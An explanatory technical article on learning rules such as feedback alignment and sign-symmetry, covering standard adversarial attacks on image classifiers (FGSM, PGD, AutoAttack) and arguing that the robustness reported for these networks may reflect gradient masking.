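# Adversarial robustness of networks trained with feedback alignment and other biologically plausible learning rules

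## The learning rules and the attacks

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has slightly altered its input to cause a mistake. Neural networks trained with backpropagation (BP), the standard method of deep learning, have very little of it by default. A change too small for a person to notice is often enough to make them mislabel an image they had classified correctly. Neuroscientists also doubt that brains could run BP, and over the past decade researchers have developed alternatives that require less of a biological neuron. Several groups have since reported that networks trained with these alternatives are more robust to attack. Judging these reports requires knowing how each rule sends errors backwards through a network, because many attacks also send errors backwards.

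### Backpropagation and weight transport

A layered classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and passes it through a stack of layers. Layer $l$ multiplies the output of the layer below by a matrix of weights $W_l$, adds a vector of biases $b_l$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $f$ to each entry:

$$a_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = f(a_l), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

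The top layer produces the output $\hat{y}$, which has one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function $L$ measures how far $\hat{y}$ is from the correct answer $y$. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Each step goes against the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight.

Backpropagation computes this gradient from the top down. It starts with the output error $e$, which for the common choices of output function and loss is simply $\hat{y} - y$. Each hidden layer then receives an error signal $\delta_l$ from the layer above, and the weights change in proportion to it:

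$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\right) \odot f'(a_l), \qquad \Delta W_l = -\eta\, \delta_l\, h_{l-1}^{\top}.$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $f'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A neuron that has a large weight to a neuron with a large error receives a large share of that error.

The biological objection concerns the factor $W_{l+1}^{\top}$, which reuses the forward weights, transposed, in the backward path. In a brain, the forward and backward connections are separate synapses, and no known mechanism would keep their weights equal. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, trace the name "weight transport problem" to Stephen Grossberg and recall Francis Crick's remark that backpropagation seems to need rapid transfer of information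 back along the axon. Chemical signals do travel backwards along axons, but orders of magnitude more slowly than neural activity travels forwards.

Weight transport is one of several objections to backpropagation as a model of the brain. Liao, Leibo and Poggio (2015), in *How Important Is Weight Symmetry in Backpropagation?*, add that the forward and backward passes need different computations, and that the network must store its error gradients separately from its activities. A separate "error network" would meet both requirements, they note, but it would need an exact copy of the main network's weights, which brings back the transport problem. Etter's survey *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) repeats these objections and adds the strict separation of training from use.

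### Feedback weights that differ from the forward weights

The simplest fix keeps the forward pass unchanged and replaces $W_{l+1}^{\top}$ with another matrix. Feedback alignment (FA), from Lillicrap and colleagues, uses a random matrix $B_{l+1}$ that is drawn before training and then kept fixed. Direct feedback alignment (DFA), which Nøkland (2016) introduced in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sends the output error $e$ directly to every hidden layer, each through its own fixed random matrix. Sign-symmetry, from Liao and colleagues, keeps the sign of each forward weight but discards its magnitude. It has three variants. Uniform (uSF) gives every feedback weight the same magnitude, fixed random magnitude (frSF) sets the magnitudes once using a matrix $M$ of random numbers between 0 and 1, and batchwise random magnitude (brSF) draws a new $M$ after each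 weight update.

| Rule | Error signal $\delta_l$ at a hidden layer | What the backward path knows about the forward weights | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | $(W_{l+1}^{\top}\delta_{l+1}) \odot f'(a_l)$ | everything | 10.0% |
| FA | $(B_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot f'(a_l)$ | nothing | 29.6% |
| DFA | $(B_l\, e) \odot f'(a_l)$ | nothing | 32.2% |
| uSF | $(\mathrm{sign}(W_{l+1}^{\top})\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot f'(a_l)$ | signs | 10.6% |
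| frSF | $((M \circ \mathrm{sign}(W_{l+1}^{\top}))\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot f'(a_l)$, $M$ fixed | signs | 11.2% |
| brSF | as frSF, $M$ redrawn after each update | signs | 11.1% |

The error rates come from *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021), which trained the same 20-layer network (a ResNet-20) with each rule on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every rule in the table uses the same forward pass and the same form of weight update as backpropagation, so the trained network runs like any other.

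FA still passes the error down layer by layer, while DFA sends it to layer 1 without going through the layers in between. Sign-symmetry is much closer to backpropagation, since it still transports one bit per weight. Liao and colleagues compared the variants on 15 datasets and found that the magnitudes of the feedback weights hardly mattered, but performance fell as more of their signs disagreed with those of the forward weights. They also found that the rules needed additional measures to train stably. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, plain uSF often had exploding gradients and ended at 88.65% error, about the same as guessing. With batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity within a batch of examples, the error was 0.55%, against 0.52% for ordinary gradient descent with the same normalization.

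FA performs poorly on harder tasks. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, and measured 97.4% error for FA, 39.2% for sign-symmetry and 30.1% for backpropagation. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack. Low clean accuracy affects any comparison of robustness because it leaves little room for accuracy to fall under attack.

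### Why feedback alignment learns at all

Lillicrap and colleagues use a condition on angles to explain how a network can learn from random feedback. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, $h = W_0 x$ and $y = Wh$, and let $e$ be the target minus the output. Backpropagation sends the hidden layer the vector $W^{\top}e$, while feedback alignment sends $Be$, where $B$ is the random feedback matrix. The inner product of the two vectors is $e^{\top}WBe$. If it is positive on average, the vectors lie within 90° of each other, and a step along $Be$ still lowers the loss, though less steeply than the best step.

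At the start of training $B$ and $W$ have nothing to do with each other and the angle is close to 90°. It then shrinks, although $B$ never changes, because $W$ moves. The hidden weights change by $\Delta W_0 \propto B e x^{\top}$, so traces of $B$ build up in $W_0$. The output weights change by $\Delta W \propto e h^{\top} = e x^{\top} W_0^{\top}$, which contains $W_0$ and with it those traces. For a single example whose error keeps its direction, putting the first expression into the second gives a term

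$$\Delta W \propto \lVert x \rVert^2 \; e e^{\top} B^{\top},$$

whose inner product with $B^{\top}$ is $\lVert x \rVert^2 \lVert Be \rVert^2$ and so never negative. The forward weights drift towards the transpose of the feedback weights. Lillicrap and colleagues made the process visible by freezing one layer at a time: after $W_0$ had learned alone, and then $W$ alone, the error signals through $B$ had become useful to the hidden layer. On MNIST their nonlinear network reached 2.1% error with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation.

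The alignment is partial and depends on the network and how it is trained. In the linear experiment the angle fell but never reached zero. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021), a mathematical analysis of two-layer networks, shows that the forward weights align with the random ones only when training includes regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small. In the ImageNet networks of Akrout and colleagues, the angle between the FA error signal and the backpropagation signal stayed above 80° in most layers, barely better than a random direction. The error signal in a large FA network can therefore be a poor guide to the true gradient.

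DFA relies on the same effect. Nøkland points out that with targets of 0 or 1 and cross-entropy loss, the sign of each output error for a given example stays the same throughout training. The direct signal $B_l e$ therefore keeps a fairly steady direction, which lets the forward weights adapt to it. He showed that such a network can reach zero training error, though his theorem does not guarantee convergence.

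### Hebbian rules, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Hebbian rules depart further from backpropagation. They change a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. In the simplest form, the change is the product of the two activities and a learning rate. Because these rules use neither an error signal nor labels, a classifier trained with them usually has a final layer trained on labels in the ordinary way. SoftHebb is a Hebbian rule in which the neurons in a layer compete to respond.

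In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next. With the input and the correct answer held fixed, the activities settle into values that reduce the prediction errors. Each weight's update then depends only on the error and the activity at its two ends.

Equilibrium propagation trains networks that have an energy function and whose connected neurons influence each other until the network settles. The network settles once with only the input applied, and again with its output pushed slightly towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two settled states, which approximates the backpropagation gradient when the push is very small.

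### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a network misclassifies it. "Slightly" needs a definition, and the usual one puts a cap on the change to any single pixel. The attacker may choose any $x'$ with

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty = \max_i \lvert x'_i - x_i \rvert \le \varepsilon.$$

This is the L-infinity limit, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation size. All pixels may move at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$.

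Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why such a small budget does so much harm. If a neuron computes $w^{\top}x$ over $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change per pixel stays fixed. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the sum rises by more than 10. In their demonstration on ImageNet, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that a large network gave.

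The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on the pixel scale. On MNIST, with pixels between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink), Goodfellow and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and people can still easily read the altered digits. At 0.5 the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and at 1 any image can become any other, so no classifier could withstand an ideal attacker at either value. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, but on rescaled data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.

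### One step of FGSM and one step of PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which for each pixel gives the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases. Suppose three pixels have values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.99, the gradients at them are 0.004, −0.0001 and 0.2, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. The attacker raises the first and third pixels by 0.03 because their gradients are positive, and lowers the second by 0.03 because its gradient is negative. This gives 0.53, 0.17 and 1.02, and the attacker cuts the last value back to 1.00, the maximum for a pixel. The sizes of the gradients do not affect the result. If the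 loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the limit could raise it more, and it would rise by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values.

FGSM does damage because the signs of its perturbation match those of the gradient. Random noise of the same size has an average dot product of zero with the gradient or any other fixed direction, and Goodfellow and colleagues observe that it often has essentially no effect. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

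Real networks are not straight-line functions, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

$S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside its permitted interval to the nearest edge. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the first pixel above goes from 0.50 to 0.51. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the altered image, and some pixels may reverse direction. If the first pixel keeps rising, it reaches 0.53 after three steps. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53.

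Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD misses by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around the same image. Because the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, they conjectured that no attack based on input gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The conjecture depends on the attacker having the correct gradient. The strength of the test also depends on the number of steps. The basic iterative method (BIM), which several of the robustness papers use, is PGD started from the unaltered image, and a run of five or ten steps is a weaker test than a long PGD run with restarts.

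### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the network, normally through its gradient. FGSM, BIM and PGD are white-box attacks when the attacker computes $\nabla_x L$ on the target itself.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network, often one trained on the same data, and applies it to the target. This works because networks with different architectures and training sets often misclassify the same altered images. Transfer attacks usually work less well than direct attacks. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

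Gradient-free attacks use only the target network's outputs in response to queries. The Boundary Attack starts with a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and gradually reduces the alteration while keeping the image misclassified. HopSkipJump works similarly but needs fewer queries because it estimates the direction of the gradient from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Neither attack needs a backward pass through any network. Many authors call both transfer and gradient-free attacks "black-box", but the difference matters for learning rules because a transfer attack still depends on a backward pass through the substitute network.

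### Why anyone expected a link

The expectation that biologically plausible learning rules might improve robustness came partly from comparisons with human perception. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the brittleness of artificial networks as something that human perception does not generally share. If brains resist these perturbations and probably do not learn by backpropagation, the learning rule may be part of the reason. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) mentions together that the brain uses local learning rules and that biological networks are more robust to adversarial perturbations than artificial ones.

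The argument is weak in two places. People are not wholly immune to adversarial images. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that images that fool many networks also sway people who have little time to look. The effect may be small, since *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for superficial cues and the answer choices offered. Brains also differ from image classifiers in far more than the learning rule. Moreover, a more robust network is not necessarily more brain-like. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), nine adversarially trained networks had internal representations that diverged from those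 in the visual cortex of macaques.

The other part of the expectation was technical, and it is the part that the experiments pursued. A gradient attack runs the same backward pass as training, carried one layer further. With the error signals of backpropagation, the last step gives

$$\nabla_x L = W_1^{\top}\,\delta_1,$$

the exact input gradient. With the error signals of feedback alignment and a random matrix $B_1$ in the place of $W_1^{\top}$, the same procedure yields a different vector, the feedback-weight gradient. Akrout (2019) noted in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* that an attacker could compute the FGSM perturbation either way, and suspected that gradients obtained without weight transport would be too inaccurate for a successful attack. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout later gave the same reason, noise in the gradients, for expecting weaker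 white-box attacks on networks trained with any of the five rules in the table. Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025), in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, went further and called models fine-tuned with sign-symmetry inherently harder to fool with gradient attacks, because the rule's gradients are approximate. The derivative that FGSM and PGD call for, however, belongs to the forward computation. It contains the matrices $W_l$ and no $B_l$, and an attacker who holds the weights can compute it whichever rule produced them.

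## Two ways a training rule could make a network harder to attack

A training rule could protect a network in two ways. It could make the gradient less useful to an attacker, in which case the adversarial examples still exist and a better attack can find them. It could also make the network learn a function whose output changes less when the input changes. Gradient attacks alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because accuracy under attack stays high in both.

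### The exact input gradient contains only forward weights

Take a network with $N$ layers, and let $D_l$ be the diagonal matrix that holds the slopes $f'(a_l)$ of layer $l$. The chain rule, followed from the loss down to the pixels, gives

$$\nabla_x L = W_1^{\top} D_1\, W_2^{\top} D_2 \cdots D_{N-1}\, W_N^{\top}\, e.$$

Every factor comes from the forward computation. The slopes depend on the activities $a_l$, which follow from the forward weights and biases, and $e$ depends on the output and the label. The feedback matrices affect this expression only through their influence on the forward weights during training. If backpropagation had reached the same weights, the network would have the same gradient at every image and the same adversarial examples.

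Attack software can compute the wrong gradient for a network trained with feedback alignment. In a library such as PyTorch, each layer has a forward function and a backward function, and requesting a gradient runs the backward functions in turn. A programmer who implements feedback alignment normally replaces only the backward function. BioTorch, the open-source library that Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout built for their benchmark, supplies ready-made layers for five such rules and converts an existing network to any of them with one command. If an attack package then requests the gradient at the pixels, it runs the replacement functions, and the result is not $\nabla_x L$.

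An attacker who has the weights can easily avoid this by copying every $W_l$ and $b_l$ into a network of ordinary layers and attacking the copy. The copy gives the same output as the original for every input, so any input that fools the copy also fools the original.

### What happens when the attack reuses the FA backward pass

Suppose the attacker does not make the copy. The FA backward pass, carried on to the pixels, returns the feedback-weight gradient

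$$\tilde g = B_1 D_1\, B_2 D_2 \cdots D_{N-1}\, B_N\, e.$$

How close $\tilde g$ comes to $\nabla_x L$ depends on how well each $B_l$ matches $W_l^{\top}$. FA sends the error to layer 1 through $B_2$, to layer 2 through $B_3$, and so on. No update uses $B_1$, which would connect the first layer to the pixels and exists only because the software gives every layer a feedback matrix.

Nothing can therefore align $W_1$ with $B_1$. $W_2$ aligns with $B_2$ because $B_2$ influences how $W_1$ changes during training. $B_1$ would have to influence something below $W_1$ in the same way, but only the image is below $W_1$, and training does not change it.

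The attack direction is then random. Feedback weights usually come from a distribution symmetric about zero, so $B_1$ and $-B_1$ are equally likely. *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014), an early account of the rule, used values between −0.5 and 0.5. Replacing $B_1$ with $-B_1$ leaves the trained network unchanged but reverses the perturbation. For small $\varepsilon$, if one of the two perturbations raises the loss, the other lowers it by the same amount, so the attack gains nothing on average over the draws of $B_1$.

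In a fully connected network with independent entries in $B_1$, each value in $\tilde g$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other pixels and of $W_1$, so the sign perturbation moves each pixel in a random direction. A convolutional first layer applies the same small filters across the image, so the signs at neighbouring pixels are correlated, but they are still unrelated to the true gradient.

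Better alignment in the upper layers does not help this attacker, because the last multiplication by $B_1$ would scramble $\delta_1$ even if $B_2$ to $B_N$ matched the forward weights perfectly and $\delta_1$ were exact. More steps do not help much either, because PGD multiplies by the same $B_1$ at each step. As long as $\delta_1$ changes little, every step points in nearly the same wrong direction.

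### How much weaker a random perturbation is

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. It is a derivation from the definitions above, not a measurement. Assume the loss is linear within the permitted range, so that a perturbation $r$ changes it by $g^{\top} r$, where $g = \nabla_x L$. The FGSM perturbation, $r = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, then gives

$$\Delta L_{\text{exact}} = \varepsilon \sum_i \lvert g_i \rvert = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 .$$

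With random signs, $r = \varepsilon s$, where each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The terms $g_i s_i$ then mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and its typical size, the standard deviation, is

$$\Delta L_{\text{random}} \approx \varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2} = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2 .$$

If all $n$ gradient entries have the same magnitude $c$, the first expression is $\varepsilon c n$ and the second is $\varepsilon c \sqrt{n}$, so their ratio is $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio is 28 for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, and about 55 for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values.

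| Perturbation | Change in loss, in units of $\varepsilon c$: MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| All signs match the gradient | +784 | +3,072 |
| 60% of signs match | +157 | +614 |
| Random signs, typical size | ±28 | ±55 |

With $c = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on MNIST, the exact attack adds 3.92 to the cross-entropy loss, and a random one typically adds or subtracts 0.14. If the network starts out giving the right digit a probability of 99%, adding 3.92 to the loss lowers that probability to 2%, and adding 0.14 lowers it to 86%. To match the exact attack, a random attack would need an $\varepsilon$ 28 times as large, which is 2.8 when the whole range from black to white is 1. The chance that random signs achieve even a tenth of the exact attack's effect is about 1 in 400 on MNIST and far less than one in a million on CIFAR.

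The exact attack has its greatest advantage when all entries are equal, so $\sqrt{n}$ is an upper limit on the ratio. With normally distributed entries the ratio falls to 22 for MNIST and 44 for CIFAR, and if only 100 pixels matter it is at most 10. Real losses also curve, and random noise with a large enough $\varepsilon$ will break a network that withstands small noise. By this calculation, accuracy under a feedback-weight attack on an FA network should stay close to clean accuracy while $\varepsilon$ is small, even if the network is no more robust than its BP counterpart.

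An inaccurate gradient can still be useful to an attacker. In the middle row of the table, an attack using a gradient with only 60% of its signs correct does 11 times as much damage on CIFAR as random noise.

### Why sign-symmetry should leave a partly useful direction

Sign-symmetry also never uses its first feedback matrix in an update. But it computes this matrix from $W_1$, as $\mathrm{sign}(W_1^{\top})$, so the matrix agrees with the forward weights without an alignment process.

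Robertson and Koyejo (2024), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound on this agreement. In a layer with $n$ weights, the cosine of the angle between the weights and their signs is at least $1/\sqrt{n}$, and it falls that low only if a single weight dominates all the others. In ordinary layers the cosine is much higher. For normally distributed weights it is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, an angle of 37°. The random magnitudes of frSF and brSF, uniform between 0 and 1, lower it to 0.69, or 46°. By these derived figures, uSF should be a better source of attack directions than the other two, and the curves of Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout follow that order.

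Akrout and colleagues point out that the error in $\delta_l$ builds up from small mismatches in all the layers above, so agreement is worst near the input. In their ResNet-50, sign-symmetry tracked the true error signals less accurately than their learned feedback weights did. As a rough estimate, if the mismatches behave like independent noise, the cosines multiply, giving about 0.32 at the pixels after five uSF layers and about 0.16 after five frSF layers. When the gradient entries are normally distributed, a sign perturbation with cosine $\rho$ achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the exact attack's effect. The five-layer uSF attack would then have about a third of the exact attack's effect, which on CIFAR is still about 14 times the typical effect of random noise.

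By the same estimate, the advantage over noise would vanish after about 17 plain layers. A deep ResNet should keep more of the signal, because trained weights are not independent random values and the shortcuts carry the error past the weights. Sign-symmetry should produce an attack of intermediate strength, so the network would look somewhat robust even if its function were as sensitive as a BP network's.

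DFA has no backward path between neighbouring layers, so the usefulness of the attack direction depends on how the code carries the error signal to the pixels. If the code multiplies the DFA signal at layer 1 by $W_1^{\top}$, the direction is partly useful, because layer 1 learns from that signal. If it instead sends the error $e$ to the pixels through another random matrix, the argument about $B_1$ applies again, because no weight update uses that matrix. Hebbian rules have no error signal to reuse, so a gradient attack on a Hebbian network has to differentiate the forward pass in the ordinary way.

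### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Gradient masking makes a network appear robust because the attack receives a useless gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and that were said to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. One cause of masking is "shattered" gradients, which are missing or incorrect because of how the defence works, often because it uses an operation with no useful derivative. The feedback-weight gradient is incorrect in the same way, but the forward pass is differentiable and the correct gradient can be obtained without extra computation.

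They also described symptoms that reveal masking even when its cause is unknown. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned these and other symptoms into a checklist. The right-hand column below is a derivation of how the main checks apply to an FA network attacked through an unaligned $B_1$.

| Check | Sound white-box attack | Attack through an unaligned $B_1$ |
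|---|---|---|
| One step against many steps | Many steps do at least as much damage | Little difference |
| Gradient-free attack at the same $\varepsilon$ | Does no more damage than the white-box attack | Does more damage |
| Random perturbations at the same $\varepsilon$ | Do much less damage | Do about as much damage |
| Very large $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy falls to chance or below | Accuracy falls only when random noise alone would break the network |

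The comparison with gradient-free attacks works because a white-box attacker has everything a gradient-free attacker has, plus the weights. If he does worse, he is using the extra information badly. The comparison is only fair when both attacks face the same perturbation limit on the same images and the gradient-free attack has enough queries, since the failure of a weak gradient-free attack proves nothing.

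Berriche and colleagues cite both works as models for their evaluation. They expected sign-symmetry to make a network more robust to gradient attacks but leave it as vulnerable as a BP network to gradient-free ones, and they ran gradient-free attacks to demonstrate this. They presented the pattern as evidence that the benefit is specific to sign-symmetry. By the checklist's standards, masking would also produce this pattern.

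With pixels in $[0,1]$, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can turn every image the same grey. A classifier that gives these identical images the same label has at most 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. If the measured accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is above 10%, the attack has failed to find perturbations that exist.

On a 0-to-1 pixel scale with clipping, an attack at $\varepsilon = 1$ turns every pixel black or white regardless of its original value, so even random signs should succeed. An accuracy curve that stays flat up to $\varepsilon = 1$, like the one near 97% that Akrout reported for FA networks on MNIST, is therefore hard to explain by a misdirected gradient alone. One possible explanation is that the gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack would return the image unchanged.

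Zero gradients can also arise when the attacker uses the right formula. When a network's prediction has very high confidence, the output error $e$ is tiny, and 32-bit arithmetic can round it to zero. Rules that let forward weights grow without limit make this more likely. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout found that the forward weights in the first layers of a DFA-trained ResNet-56 became far larger than the feedback weights with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not with Adam. Copying the weights into ordinary layers removes the feedback matrices from the attack but does not fix this numerical problem.

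### BPDA and AutoAttack

Some networks contain an operation whose true derivative is useless. For example, a defence may round every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classification. The rounded value is constant almost everywhere and jumps at a few points, so its derivative is zero or undefined, and no gradient reaches the pixels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker chooses a smooth function $q$ that behaves much like the awkward operation $r$, so that $q(x) \approx r(x)$. He computes the forward pass with the real $r$, and uses the derivative of $q$ in the backward pass:

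$$\text{forward: } u = r(x), \qquad \text{backward: } \nabla_x L \approx \left(\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_u L .$$

For rounding, $q(x) = x$ is enough, since the rounded image is close to the original. The backward pass then skips the rounding. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attacker takes more steps to compensate.

Like feedback alignment, BPDA uses the real function in the forward pass and a substitute in the backward pass. In BPDA the attacker picks a substitute that resembles the forward operation, while $B_1$ resembles nothing in the network. Sign-symmetry falls in between. BPDA is useful when part of the forward pass is discrete or hidden, but it is unnecessary against an FA network whose weights the attacker knows, because the best possible substitute for $B_1$ is $W_1^{\top}$. In Berriche and colleagues' image-retrieval tests, for example,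 the network has a discrete last step that reduces each picture to a 32-bit code by taking signs, and the attacks replace that step with a smooth surrogate.

AutoAttack addresses a different weakness, which is that researchers choose the settings of their own attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if the network withstands all four:

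- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself to progress.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that does not change when all the output scores are shifted or multiplied by a constant.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class.
- The Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random positions and keeps a change if the output scores show that it helped.

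The second loss deals with the rounding problem of overconfident networks. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, then

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Multiplying every score by 100 does not change this ratio, so large forward weights can no longer shrink the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

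A replaced backward function also affects AutoAttack, because three of its four attacks request gradients and would receive $\tilde g$ on an FA network built from BioTorch-style layers. Only the Square Attack would be unaffected. Researchers still have to copy the weights into ordinary layers before running AutoAttack, and they should compare the four attacks separately, since a Square Attack that beats the other three is a sign of masking. The "APGD" in the study by Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout is averaged PGD, which averages several gradient estimates at each step, not AutoAttack's Auto-PGD. Averaging helps against noise that varies between estimates, but it does not correct for a fixed wrong matrix, which makes every estimate wrong in the same way.

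In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried to design attacks against them. Their general point was that an attack has to be adapted to the defence. For networks trained with feedback weights, this means little more than ignoring those weights.

### What theory says about the function that FA learns

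The second route needs no defect in the attack. Let $m(x) = z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j$ be the margin, the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. By the same linear argument as before, a sign perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x m \rVert_1$, so the smallest perturbation that changes the label is roughly

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x m(x) \rVert_1}.$$

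This ratio is the adversarial distance, and a training rule actually makes a network more robust only if it increases it. A larger margin alone is not enough, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged. The distance also has to be weighed against clean accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same label has an infinite adversarial distance on the tenth of the images it gets right.

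A training rule can favour some solutions over others without being designed to, a tendency called implicit regularization. Several groups have studied it for FA, usually starting with linear networks, where the whole calculation is possible.

Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021), in *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, reduced a two-layer linear network, under suitable assumptions about its starting weights, to independent pairs of numbers. Each pair $\theta_1, \theta_2$ has to learn one component of the target, of size $\lambda$, and the feedback matrix contributes a single positive constant $d$:

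$$\dot\theta_1 = d\,(\lambda - \theta_2\theta_1), \qquad \dot\theta_2 = (\lambda - \theta_2\theta_1)\,\theta_1 .$$

The dots denote rates of change during training. The network's output depends only on the product $\theta_2\theta_1$, and they proved that this product always converges to $\lambda$. Every point where FA stops is a global minimum of the loss. The constant $d$ determines the size of each weight. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that $\theta_2 - \theta_1^2/2d$ stays constant. With both weights starting at zero and $\lambda = 3$, a feedback constant of 2 gives $\theta_1 = 2.29$ and $\theta_2 = 1.31$, while a constant of 0.5 gives 1.44 and 2.08. The product is 3 in both cases, so the two networks compute the same function and are equally sensitive to the input.

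FA can reach this solution by a different route from ordinary gradient descent, which tends to learn the large components of a problem first. Girotti and colleagues found starting values for which FA learns the small components first. They called this implicit anti-regularization, because small components often reflect noise in the data. They also gave an initialization that avoids it, and noted that random starting values are less likely to produce it when the components are larger. Stopping such a run early would give a different function from the one BP gives, but that function would rely on the small components, so there is little reason to expect it to be more robust.

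Robertson and Koyejo generalized the conserved quantity to nonlinear networks. For any network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged, and for any differentiable loss, they proved that each hidden unit $j$ satisfies

$$\bigl\langle W_{\text{out}}^{(j)}, B^{(j)} \bigr\rangle - \tfrac12 \bigl\lVert W_{\text{in}}^{(j)} \bigr\rVert^2 = \text{constant during training.}$$

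Here $W_{\text{in}}^{(j)}$ and $W_{\text{out}}^{(j)}$ are the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and $B^{(j)}$ are its feedback weights. The law holds exactly for infinitely small training steps, and measurements on MNIST followed it approximately, with larger deviations in narrow networks. Under this law, a unit's incoming weights can grow only if its outgoing weights come to agree more with its feedback weights, which explains why alignment persists.

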